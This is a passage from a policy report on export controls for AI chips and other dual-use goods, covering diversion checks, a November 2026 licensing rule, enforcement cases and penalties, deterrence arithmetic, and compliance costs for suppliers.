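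Nvidia was nevertheless well placed to notice a customer's total purchases across server makers, which no single server maker could see, because all the chips pass through Nvidia. For most of this period customers wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, so it could have required server makers to name the final customer for each large order as a condition of getting any.

The totals could easily have been checked against the electricity the servers would need. At full power, the 5,000 to 8,300 servers in the Super Micro case would draw between 70 and 85 megawatts (about 14 kilowatts for each B200 server and 10 for each H100 server). That is at least seven times the 10 megawatts above which BIS advised sellers in May 2025 to look more closely. A data centre of that size has a grid connection, a building and usually a planning record, so if the buyer has none of these, the servers are somewhere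 else. The same calculation for $12 billion of chips gives well over 300 megawatts, which would be a very large operation for a company that few people in the industry had heard of.

A buyer with a real data centre passes this check, and can still send on a fifth of its servers or rent all of them to a barred company. The check also doesn't cover small domestic purchases like those in Operation Gatekeeper. To run it, Nvidia would have had to ask server makers for their customers' names, which they regard as commercial secrets, and those server makers might one day buy from a competitor. Nvidia had little reason to ask while each order looked lawful.

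### Licences for five countries

The main change in American law since the Megaspeed affair became public is a BIS rule of November 2026. It controls data centres that serve Chinese companies and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

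This would matter for a company like Megaspeed. Singapore would no longer count as a safe destination, so an order would need an application, which an official would read before the chips shipped. The official could refuse it without proving anything, and wouldn't have to send Nvidia a warning letter that might reach the suspect. BIS would also learn who was buying chips, how many, and for which site, and its inspectors could use this later.

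The rule would help less against false papers. An applicant that hides behind front companies, as Shao allegedly did, could give a licensing officer the same story it gave the seller. The officer has access to intelligence that the seller lacks, but MKS's customers in Shanghai still got licences using invented names. Smugglers can also move to a country that doesn't yet need a licence for advanced chips, such as the Philippines, until the secretary extends the requirement to it. BIS evidently expects this, since it has threatened penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

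Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if they meet reporting requirements. This spares the big American cloud providers, which run data centres across the region and can be held to account in American courts if they lie. But the buyers in Operation Gatekeeper also operated inside the United States. A front company with a real office in Texas could order servers for a warehouse in Johor without a licence, and only its reports would reveal that it was a front. BIS will need to read those reports as sceptically as it reads a licence application from an unknown Malaysian company.

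Licensed chips can also be diverted after they arrive. Under the policy of January 2026, BIS considers allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved customers in China, on conditions meant to keep the chips from the military. Teter testified that Kessler sent him draft conditions, that he showed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, and that he passed their edits back to the government. He also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to sell H200s through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix. When committee staff or members raised reports that these firms might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether diversion within China mattered. It does matter under the conditions, because the exporter has to certify that neither the customer nor its remote users are military, and it cannot do that honestly if it doesn't care which Chinese company receives the chips.

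## Enforcement: who was punished, and how heavily

Only governments can punish companies for breaking export controls. When a government breaks a promise it made under one of the regimes, the other participants can do little more than complain.

### When a government breaks its promise

*Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, examines how well participants kept their commitments. It draws on the notices that governments send one another after refusing an export, which outsiders rarely see. The notices are meant to stop buyers from seeking the same goods from another country.

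The auditors counted 951 notices of refused licences, 66 per cent of them from three countries. Depending on the regime, 45 to 65 per cent of participants had never sent one. Some may have had nothing to report, because countries with little chemical or electronics industry receive few licence applications. But Australia, France and Japan also informally discouraged exporters from applying for licences they were unlikely to get, so there was no refusal to report. Only Wassenaar had set reporting deadlines, and its participants met them about 36 per cent of the time, although its secretariat objected that the database was still incomplete.

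The United States sent a large share of the notices, yet between 1996 and 2002 it did not tell the Australia Group about 27 refusals of goods on the group's own lists. The buyers were in countries such as China, India and Syria, and 15 of the refusals were for possible ingredients of chemical weapons. The State Department said it had refused these exports for other reasons. However, its records showed that officials had reviewed 13 of them for chemical and biological weapons risks, and it could not explain why it had not reported those 13.

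A more serious case came in January 2001, when Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India's Tarapur power station. Participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group had promised not to supply countries that kept some nuclear facilities closed to inspectors, as India did. Russia claimed a safety exemption, but 32 of the 34 participants had declared a month earlier that the sale would break its commitments. Several governments and the EU protested, but Russia suffered no other penalty. Such protests were common. Boese, in *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak*, reports that GAO auditors received copies of roughly 100 that Washington had sent to a dozen governments between 1998 and 2002.

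In 2008 the group exempted India from the rule at the United States' urging, so the group now permits sales like the one to Tarapur. Participants have agreed on catch-all clauses but still disagree about how much an exporter must know, a disagreement GAO had criticised. The consensus rule that lets Russia block changes to the lists would also let it block any penalty on itself.

The United States now seeks leverage through trade agreements. In its annual report for 2025, BIS describes agreements that oblige several countries to align their export controls with American ones and to cooperate on enforcement. A government that ignores such an agreement may face higher American tariffs, which the export control regimes cannot impose.

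### Two chemical cases

In the 1980s, the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make mustard gas. Italian police arrested him in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he went free and fled to Iraq, where he lived until the invasion of 2003. After he returned to the Netherlands, Dutch prosecutors charged him with complicity in war crimes and genocide.

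In December 2005 a court in The Hague found that Frans van Anraat knew what Iraq would do with the chemical he supplied, and convicted him of complicity in war crimes. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew Iraq's leaders intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. The court sentenced him to 15 years in prison, which higher courts raised to 17 and then cut to 16 and a half. Few suppliers have received a sentence like this, and it came 17 years after his last deliveries.

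In February 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies that had sent 168 tonnes of isopropanol to Syria between 2014 and 2016. Isopropanol is a common solvent and disinfectant, but also an ingredient of sarin. EU sanctions had required a licence for its concentrated form since 2013. The companies, a chemical trader and two firms that handled customs papers and freight, said they had not known about the requirement. The court fined them and gave two managers suspended prison sentences of four and twelve months. Prosecutors did not have to prove that any of the isopropanol had gone into a weapon.

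The two sentences differ so much largely because the offences were different. Dutch prosecutors had to prove what van Anraat knew about the gas attacks, whereas the offence in Antwerp was shipping without a licence, which customs records could prove.

### Strict liability and wilfulness

American export law allows both civil and criminal cases. In a civil case, BIS generally has to show only that a company exported something without a required licence, a standard lawyers call strict liability. The main prohibition, which BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) quotes, does not mention what the company knew. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted "knowingly and willfully", as the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with the software company Cadence sets out. American courts generally take this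 to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke.

Suppose a distributor illegally sells to a company on the Entity List because its screening software missed an unusual spelling of the company's name. BIS can fine the distributor. If a salesman chose that spelling to get past the software, prosecutors can charge him with a crime.

Strict liability is less useful against suppliers of AI data centres. The November 2026 rule requires a licence only if the seller knows about the Chinese tenants, so BIS cannot penalise a seller that did not know about them for failing to get one.

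Each criminal violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and a civil penalty can reach $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (BIS's *Penalties*). Agencies normally raise the $374,474 figure for inflation every year, but it has not changed in 2026 because a government shutdown left them without the necessary price data (Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*). BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from all trade in goods under US export jurisdiction and forbids others from taking part in such trade with it.

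### Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials

In August 2020 BIS extended its controls on Huawei to many goods made abroad with American technology. Two of the three companies that made hard disk drives stopped selling to Huawei. The third, Seagate, announced that it would continue and became Huawei's only supplier of drives. BIS (2023) found that Seagate had sold Huawei 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion by September 2021, and had given it more than $1 billion in credit. Seagate said it had believed the sales were legal. It agreed to pay $300 million.

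Cadence, a California maker of chip design software and hardware, supplied China's National University of Defense Technology from 2015 to 2020. The university was on the Entity List because BIS believed its supercomputers supported nuclear weapons simulations. Cadence sold through an account in the name of Central South CAD Center, an alias for the university, and Cadence employees installed equipment on the university's campus. According to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff on the day of the listing to say that sales would need a licence. Three months later the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

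Cadence's staff in China hid the real customer from its compliance office, much as MKS Instruments' Shanghai office had deceived its headquarters. Prosecutors never charged MKS, but Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and accepted responsibility for what its employees had done. The cases may have ended differently because people outside Cadence's sales office also had reason to know who the customer was. When Cadence stopped selling to the alias in 2020, it agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip company with close ties to the university.

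Applied Materials, also from California, makes machines for chip factories. In September 2020 it received an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for sales to SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, and in December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. The company applied for licences but, while it waited, shipped partly built ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon, from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary. The subsidiary finished and tested the machines, then sent them to SMIC.

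Applied Materials' trade office reasoned that the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines into Korean goods outside American export law. BIS replied that this test comes from customs law and is not in the export regulations. Almost all the parts had come from Massachusetts, and the company had set up the process for a single customer. BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules but still imposed the maximum civil penalty of $252.5 million. Applied Materials (2026) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without action.

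Prosecutors gave no public reason for dropping the case, but a sincere mistake about the law would explain it. The mistake also suited the company, whose executives worried that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. The company had applied to BIS for more than 1,100 licences over the years and could easily have asked whether its reading was right.

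| Company | Illegal sales | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of sales | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 | Civil settlement |
| Cadence (2025) | $45.3 million | Over $140 million, including forfeiture | About 3.1 | Guilty plea and civil settlement |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2 | Civil settlement |

Oddly, Seagate paid a much smaller fine relative to the value of the transactions than Applied Materials did for misreading a rule, even though Seagate had carried on openly after its competitors stopped. This is partly because BIS changed its penalty guidelines in 2024, after the Seagate fine, to tie fines more directly to transaction value. When BIS fined Seagate, it stressed that the fine was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit from the sales. The maximum fine would have been $2.2 billion,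 about a fifth of Seagate's yearly revenue.

The Applied Materials penalty raises a different problem. If BIS imposes the maximum civil penalty for a misunderstanding, it cannot impose a higher one on a company that breaks the same rule on purpose. A heavier punishment would require prosecutors to prove wilfulness, as they did with Cadence's emails.

### When does a fine deter?

If a company makes an illegal sale worth $100 million at a profit margin of 50 per cent, it earns $50 million. Suppose the fine is twice the value of the sale, or $200 million, and the chance of paying it is *p*. The expected fine is then *p* × $200 million, which exceeds the profit only if *p* is greater than 50/200, or 25 per cent. In general, the break-even chance is the profit margin divided by the ratio of the fine to the value of the sale.

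A fine based on sales deters a company with low margins much more than one with high margins. If the fine is twice the value of the sale, a server reseller with a 10 per cent margin breaks even on an illegal sale when the chance of being fined is 5 per cent. A chip designer that keeps 70 per cent of the price breaks even at 35 per cent.

BIS estimated that Seagate made at most $150 million from Huawei, so the sales were worthwhile unless Seagate expected nearly a 50 per cent chance of its $300 million fine. At the maximum fine, a 7 per cent chance would have been enough to make them not worthwhile. The authorities treated all of Cadence's $45.3 million in illegal sales as gain, which is reasonable for software that costs little to copy. Although Cadence paid three times the value of the sales, they were worthwhile if it expected less than about a 32 per cent chance of that penalty.

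The sum leaves out the value of keeping a customer. Applied Materials expected to lose between $112 million and $150 million a year in sales if SMIC bought its ion implanters elsewhere, and over $1 billion a year if it lost all of SMIC's business. Delay also makes a fine cheaper. Applied Materials paid more than three years after its last violation. Tom's Hardware's *Seagate Hit with $300 Million Fine for Shipping 7.4 Million HDDs* reports that Seagate could pay in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, those payments were worth about $264 million at the start.

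A company that gets caught also pays for lawyers and audits, and its executives may lose their jobs. According to BIS (2026), the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the Applied Materials shipments no longer work at the company.

A denial order can do much more damage than any of these fines. When BIS activated one against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, and BIS lifted the order that July after ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. BIS also imposed denial orders on Seagate and Applied Materials, but suspended them on condition that the companies paid their fines and completed audits. BIS would find it hard to activate the order against Applied Materials because American chip factories also need its machines, as the company surely knows.

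David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the present fines "are not enough to punish and deter" (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). He compared the fixed limit of about $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million per transaction that American law allows for illegal arms exports. But the fixed limit applies only to sales below about $187,000, which is less than the price of a single eight-chip AI server. For larger sales, the limit is twice the value of the sale.

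Lawmakers have proposed raising both limits. A U.S. House bill, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would set the maximum civil penalty at $1.2 million or four times the transaction, whichever is greater. If the penalty were four times the sale, the company with a 50 per cent margin would break even at a 12.5 per cent chance of paying it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us, a site that tracks legislation. Senators introduced a bill with the same title (2026) in June.

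Another proposal, in the Office of Rep. Ryan Mackenzie's *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026), would give the government ten years to bring a case instead of five. That would raise the chance that a violator is fined, which matters as much to the expected penalty as the size of the fine. Applied Materials' first violation was more than five years old when it settled. A company under investigation can agree to pause the time limit, as Cadence did, but a company not yet under investigation can avoid a case by waiting for the limit to expire.

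### How likely is a company to pay?

Nobody knows what share of illegal exports the authorities discover. The Super Micro indictment covers perhaps 40,000 to 67,000 AI chips over about two years. If smugglers sent 140,000 a year to China, the median estimate for 2024, that one case would account for roughly 14 to 24 per cent of the two-year total. But the estimate of the total is very uncertain, and not every case that investigators find leads to a fine.

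In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions and sent 455 warning letters. Most of the letters probably concerned minor violations, so a company that made a $100 million illegal sale could hardly count on getting only a warning. But if the company believed BIS would discover one in three such sales and fine half of the sellers it caught, it would estimate its chance of being fined at about 17 per cent. At a 50 per cent margin, it would expect to profit from the sale.

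BIS has few people to improve these odds. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said in July 2026 that its enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million that year, and that the administration had asked Congress for 669 positions and $301 million for the next (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). In its budget request a year earlier, BIS (2025) said that each agent had on average 26 cases and another 19 leads. Divided evenly, that leaves about five working days a year for each. The proposed increase may still fall short of what Kessler says is necessary, a unit "orders of magnitude larger". BIS would also need to plan how to use more staff, and GAO found that it had no long-term workforce plan even after its funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024.

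Kessler told the committee that penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that they had been "anemic" before the Trump administration. The comparison makes the increase look more impressive than it was, because 2024 was an unusually quiet year and the Seagate penalty, still the largest of its kind, dates from 2023, under President Biden. In fiscal year 2025, Cadence alone accounted for about $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. With so few large cases, the annual total is a poor measure of whether a typical violator gets caught.

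Peters also argued that enforcement pays for itself, since in fiscal year 2025 it brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution on a budget of $87 million. That is a good argument for hiring more agents, but the revenue is a poor measure of deterrence, because BIS would collect nothing if every company obeyed the law.

Because BIS discovers so few violations on its own, it encourages companies to report themselves. Under its 2024 guidelines, the starting point for the penalty in the most serious cases is up to half the legal maximum if the company reported itself, and up to the full maximum if it did not. For a $100 million sale, the penalty could therefore start at $100 million for a company that reported itself and $200 million for one that did not. A company that cared only about money would report itself only if it thought the chance of being fined otherwise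 was above 50 per cent. Companies have more reason to report themselves when managers fear prosecution, or when an employee might go to the authorities first.

### Middlemen go to prison, manufacturers pay

BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025, with prison terms totalling 2,668 months, or about three and a half years per conviction. The first ten entries on the bureau's list are all individuals. One had sent toxins and chemicals to China, and another was involved in sending a precision machine tool to Russia. Others had smuggled guns to Mexico or filed false papers for stolen cars. None of the ten cases concerned AI chips, so the number of convictions overstates how much effort the bureau puts into AI chip cases.

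Manufacturers tend to appear in civil cases instead. Besides the three large settlements, a Bosch case over software and electronics that reached a listed company ended in penalties of $36 million. Exyte, which builds chip factories, paid $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers to listed companies inside China. The Exyte case shows that BIS will punish a supplier for what happens to goods after they arrive, though the penalty was small. Cadence faced a criminal case, but the company was the sole defendant.

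The nuclear cases followed a similar pattern. Courts in Germany, Switzerland and South Africa convicted engineers and middlemen from the Khan network. The Malaysian workshop faced no charges, and police believed its managers did not know what the parts were for. Middlemen are easier to convict of wilful offences because they often have to falsify documents, which is good evidence of what they knew.

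Sales commissions make the problem worse. Cadence's sales staff in China earned commissions for meeting quotas, so an employee could profit from a sale for which the company was later fined. The risk of prison or of losing a career would deter such an employee more than a larger corporate fine.

A front company can close before BIS fines it, and may never have owned anything except the servers it passed on. Its owner can go to prison only if the police can arrest him. Van Anraat avoided trial for more than a decade by living in Baghdad. A Chinese chip broker in Shenzhen has even less reason to worry, since China does not extradite its own citizens.

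## What supplier duties cost, and who pays

Suppliers caught breaking the rules face fines and prison sentences, but suppliers that obey also bear costs, as do many of their customers. Staff have to do compliance work, licences delay or stop lawful sales, and barred customers buy elsewhere. In the long run, that revenue may help foreign rivals grow strong enough to win other customers as well. US agencies publish estimates only of the compliance work, and these are far too low.

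### Compliance work

When BIS adds a reporting duty, it has to estimate how much time companies will spend on it. For the foundry rule of January 2025, which covers advanced logic chips from all foundries worldwide, BIS expected 375 more licence applications a year, at 29.4 minutes each, and 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total. Together these come to about 570 hours, less than a third of one employee's working year.

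The 385 hours come to under 14 minutes for each of the 1,704 submissions. Some of these are probably short notices, but the vetting form that a foundry must complete for each authorised designer has 21 questions, including whether the designer's internet address is in a different region from its office and whether its senior engineers overlap with those of a listed company. A foundry that spent 14 minutes on the form would have 40 seconds for each question.

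BIS's estimate for the affiliates rule, the suspended rule on companies half-owned by listed parties, has the same weakness. At the official rate, the 245 licence applications that exporters avoid during the rule's one-year suspension would take about 120 hours. But that figure leaves out the work of tracing the shareholders of all its foreign customers, which an exporter would have to do to find out whether it needs a licence. Even the total for reports on licence exceptions is only 43,081 hours a year for about 31,785 businesses, according to PRIA's *Commerce Eases Export Rules with Simpler License Exception Reporting*. That is the equivalent of some 22 full-time employees nationwide.

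The cost of screening depends mostly on how many customers a supplier has to check. The 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers would have covered small accounts as well as large ones. A provider with 200,000 foreign accounts that spent five minutes on each would need nearly 17,000 hours, about 30 times the hours BIS expected the foundry rule to require of the whole industry. If the duty began only at 1,000 rented chips, the same provider might have a few dozen customers to check and could spend a week on each.

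Much of the cost of complying with the November 2026 rule will be for legal advice. Morrison Foerster advises data centres, cloud companies, chip designers and foundries to reassess their customer checks, supply chains and contracts. The rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, which left these companies almost no time to prepare. Shipments already in transit got a conditional 30-day grace period.

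The chip industry has complained about such abruptness since the first broad controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS, in *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2024), to take into account the harm from "regulatory complexity, uncertainty, and burden". An industry association has an interest in exaggerating this harm, but the year of doubt about the headquarters test supports the complaint. A company that cannot tell whether a sale is legal pays lawyers for an opinion and may still lose the sale.

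### Why small firms pay more

Much of the cost of compliance does not depend on how much a company sells. If a compliance officer and screening software cost $200,000 a year, that equals 4 per cent of export revenue for a company that exports $5 million a year, and 0.004 per cent for one that exports $5 billion. American space companies reported a similar pattern in *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department. The industry spent about $49 million a year on export compliance, and for its smallest suppliers the cost came to almost 8 per cent of foreign sales.

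US law normally requires an agency to analyse how a proposed rule would affect small businesses. The analysis is compulsory only when there is a proposal, and export rules are exempt from the requirement to publish one, so BIS did no such analysis for the foundry rule. The rule put 33 designers, most of them very large, on the approved list from the start. A smaller designer that wants the same status must describe its ownership and planned chips, and agree to visits by American officials.

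Small firms also know less about the rules. Export Compliance Daily's *Smaller Firms Still Surprisingly Naive About Export Compliance Obligations, Panel Says* (2025) quotes a panellist, Shagina, describing small and medium-sized companies as "much more ill-equipped to understand due diligence". She thought this partly explained why enforcement against Russia lagged, and praised BIS and the British authorities for investing in guidance.

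CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) also finds that BIS is stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry, and it proposes ways to keep the compliance burden manageable. Cutting outreach saves BIS money but raises compliance costs for firms, which have to pay lawyers to teach them what they used to learn at free seminars. The added cost is small for Nvidia, but a reseller with 20 employees may stop exporting or carry on without understanding the rules.

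### Delay and refusal

In fiscal year 2023, BIS received 37,943 licence applications, took 38 days on average to process them and refused 2 per cent (about 760), according to figures Reuters reported in August 2025. The refusal rate understates how much trade the licensing system stops, because sellers drop many sales without applying. Some applications also take much longer than the average. By August 2025, thousands were stuck, and one American official described the backlog as the longest in more than 30 years.

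Even the average wait of 38 days is expensive for AI servers. An eight-chip server that rents at $2 per chip-hour earns up to $14,600 in that time, so a data centre waiting for 500 servers loses up to $7.3 million in rental income. The chip designer may lose nothing, because it can sell the same servers to somebody else while demand exceeds supply. The buyer therefore bears most of the cost of the delay.

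The November 2026 rule makes this cost depend on the buyer's nationality. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for advanced chips, while an American competitor building nearby in Johor does not, if the exporter meets the reporting requirements. The Malaysian company bears this cost because of its neighbours' smuggling, and its customers may move to the American one, which can promise a delivery date. The exemption has a security purpose, but it also shifts business to American cloud providers.

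Foreign companies bear other costs that American estimates mostly leave out. American controls typically apply to goods wherever they go, as Timura and Toussaint (2026) explain in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, so a Korean packaging company may need American lawyers to sell to a customer in Singapore.

Nuclear exporters faced slow licensing long before chip makers did. In *Good Practice in the Compliance and Licensing of Nuclear Exports* (2015), the World Nuclear Association complains that most authorities issue no general licences for nuclear goods, although they do for some other dual-use goods. A general licence lets a company export repeatedly without applying each time. The association argues that this puts its members at a disadvantage against the aerospace and defence industries. Reactor parts may also cross several borders before final assembly, and may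 need a licence at more than one.

Only 20 of the 62 organisations the association surveyed replied, and those with bad experiences were probably the most likely to reply. The association's proposed remedy is still sensible. Reactors, spare parts and low-enriched fuel could move between members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group with a simple notification, while enrichment and reprocessing technology would continue to need individual licences. Licensing officers could then spend their time on the few sales that could lead to a bomb.

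General licences work for reactors partly because international inspectors monitor the fuel after delivery. A general licence for AI chips would have to rely on something else, such as location checks or an operator's good record. Without general licences, BIS needs enough officers to read every application. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes growing criticism from both parties of proposed cuts to the bureau's budget. If the cuts take effect as five more countries start to need licences, applicants will probably wait longer.

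### Lost sales

The best study of lost sales is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors. It compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar companies. In the days around the announcements, the affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent more than expected, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and all of them together $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank loans fell afterwards.

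The $130 billion measures the losses investors expected over many years, not an annual cost. Investors may also have taken a new listing as a sign that relations with China would get worse, so part of the fall may have had little to do with the listed customer. The later falls in profits and employment are better evidence of real damage.

Suppliers also became more likely to stop dealing with Chinese customers that the government had not restricted. A supplier might do this because it cannot tell which customer the government will list next, or because checking each one costs more than the business is worth. Honest Chinese companies therefore bear part of the burden, as do harmless buyers when a seller's screening wrongly flags them. The study found no sign that suppliers made up for the losses with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

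Nvidia's loss in 2025 is easier to trace. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to stay within US limits on sales to China, but in April 2025 the government told it that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it could no longer sell and materials it had promised to buy. It also reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

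Adding these sums would exaggerate the damage, because the charge covers money that Nvidia had already spent or committed, while the $10.5 billion is revenue, from which Nvidia would have had to pay for making the chips. Some of the loss was also temporary, because Nvidia could use the factory capacity for chips that other customers wanted. Nvidia still earned $18.8 billion in the quarter of the charge. A similar order could bankrupt a small supplier that had built a product for one Chinese customer.

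In July 2025 Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, so Beijing was responsible for part of the sales lost from then on. The H200, which BIS has considered for export since January 2026, brings back some of the business but adds costs. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, warns exporters of added compliance burdens and of the risk in certifying so much about their customers. President Trump also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States, as they must for compulsory testing.

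### Satellites after 1999

A lost sale does more lasting harm if it helps a rival grow, as American satellite makers have warned for decades. In the 1990s, two American companies helped China investigate failed launches of rockets carrying their satellites, and Congress feared that this had improved Chinese missiles. From March 1999, Congress put commercial satellites back under the rules for weapons. American makers then needed State Department approval even to discuss technical details with customers in allied countries. They also had to pay for Defense Department officials to monitor launches of their satellites on foreign rockets.

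American companies earned roughly 60 per cent of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue in the late 1990s and roughly 40 per cent by the mid-2000s. The French company Alcatel sold satellites that it advertised as free of American parts, or "ITAR-free" after the American arms regulations, and China launched some of them on its own rockets. Some of the satellites turned out to contain American components. Aeroflex, the American company that supplied them, paid an $8 million penalty in 2013 for this and other violations.

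The industry blamed the regulations. The Aerospace Industries Association estimated in 2012 that they had cost American manufacturers $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009. The world market was worth about $10 billion a year, so a loss of 20 percentage points of market share over that period comes to about the same sum. The association's estimate makes sense only if the rules caused nearly the whole decline in share.

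American makers had other problems at the same time. The telecoms crash after 2000 cut orders, European governments supported their own manufacturers, and one of Boeing's main satellite models had faulty solar panels. In the 2007 survey, American space companies attributed about $588 million a year in lost foreign sales to export controls. That is less than a third of what the association's estimate implies, although it covers somewhat different products and years. Even this lower figure comes from companies that wanted looser rules. Congress let the president relax the rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites moved to the Commerce Department's list the following year, but the ban on exports to China remained.

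The American satellite rules failed partly because Europe could already build good satellites and did not impose the same restrictions. China could therefore buy from Alcatel, while American companies lost customers in countries that nobody was worried about.

### Chinese chips at home

No European company can replace Nvidia, so the rivals that gain from the chip controls are mostly in China. Crosignani and his co-authors found that Chinese companies in other industries also turned to new Chinese suppliers when they came under export controls.

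| Source | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, May 2025 | Nvidia's share of the Chinese market | 95% four years earlier | 50% |
| Bernstein, 2025 forecast | Nvidia's share of AI chips in China | 66% in 2024 | 54% in 2025 |
| TrendForce, 2025 forecast | Foreign chips in Chinese AI servers | 63% in 2024 | About 42% in 2025 |
| IDC, reported in 2026 | Chinese makers' share of AI accelerator cards in China | – | About 41% in 2025 |

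These figures come from Nvidia's chief executive and three market research teams, and they differ mainly because the sources count different things. For example, one source may count a Chinese internet company's own chip as a domestic product and another may leave it out. Huang's 95 per cent looks high beside the others, and he was arguing against the controls when he gave it. But all four figures point to the same change. By IDC's count, Chinese makers had more than a third of the market in 2025, though Nvidia still led with about 55 per cent.

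It is unclear how much of this the controls caused. Beijing has promoted domestic chips since well before 2022, and in 2025 its officials told companies to avoid certain Nvidia products. It would probably have pushed Huawei's chips even without the controls. But Chinese companies would have resisted more strongly if they could have freely bought Nvidia's best chips, and the controls gave Huawei customers who had little choice.

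Controls on chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory counter this effect by limiting how many good chips Huawei and its suppliers can make. Nvidia loses less to its Chinese rivals while those controls hold, but the equipment makers bear a cost instead. Applied Materials, for example, feared losing all its business with SMIC. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and that the government should also invest in innovation. That investment would shift part of the cost from suppliers to taxpayers.

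### What the public gets in return

Officials justify these costs by the harm they expect to prevent. For the November 2026 rule, BIS cites the weapons and cyber-espionage that Chinese companies' models could support. In the foundry rule, it called its controls effective, though it admitted that they had not entirely prevented diversion. GAO reports BIS's view that the controls restrict China's access to key technologies. Neither BIS nor GAO quantifies the benefit in these statements.

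BIS rarely has to produce a cost-benefit analysis. American agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of significant rules, but the government did not class the foundry rule or the latest stay of the affiliates rule as significant. An official analysis would be difficult anyway, because BIS would have to show how much compute the controls keep from China, how much they delay Chinese models, and how much harm the delay prevents.

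The price of smuggled servers gives a rough idea of how much compute export controls keep from Chinese buyers. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that dealers in China sold servers with Nvidia's B200 chips for about 50 per cent more than they cost in the United States. A buyer with a fixed budget would get only about two-thirds as many, and might not be able to get them repaired. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had an obvious reason to dislike the ban, but he was also well placed to know what was holding his company back.

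It is much harder to estimate how much a chip shortage delays new models. Chinese laboratories have found ways to train with less compute in response, so having a third fewer chips would not necessarily slow their progress by a third. Researchers can measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, but the gap also depends on talent, money and data, and on what American companies publish.

Nobody has measured how much harm the delay prevents, but the possible losses are so large that a tiny effect could justify the policy. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion. If the controls cost $20 billion a year, they would pay for themselves by cutting the chance of such a war by 0.2 percentage points a year. No one could detect a change that small. The controls might even raise the chance of war, since a China that can no longer buy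 Taiwan's best chips has less to lose by attacking.

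## Lawsuits: liability to the people harmed

Fines for breaking export controls go to the government. A civilian injured by a missile containing a diverted chip gets none of that money, and neither does a hospital hacked by criminals using rented servers. To get compensation, they have to sue somebody who can pay, which often means the supplier. So far, American courts have mostly ruled for the suppliers.

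### What a victim has to prove

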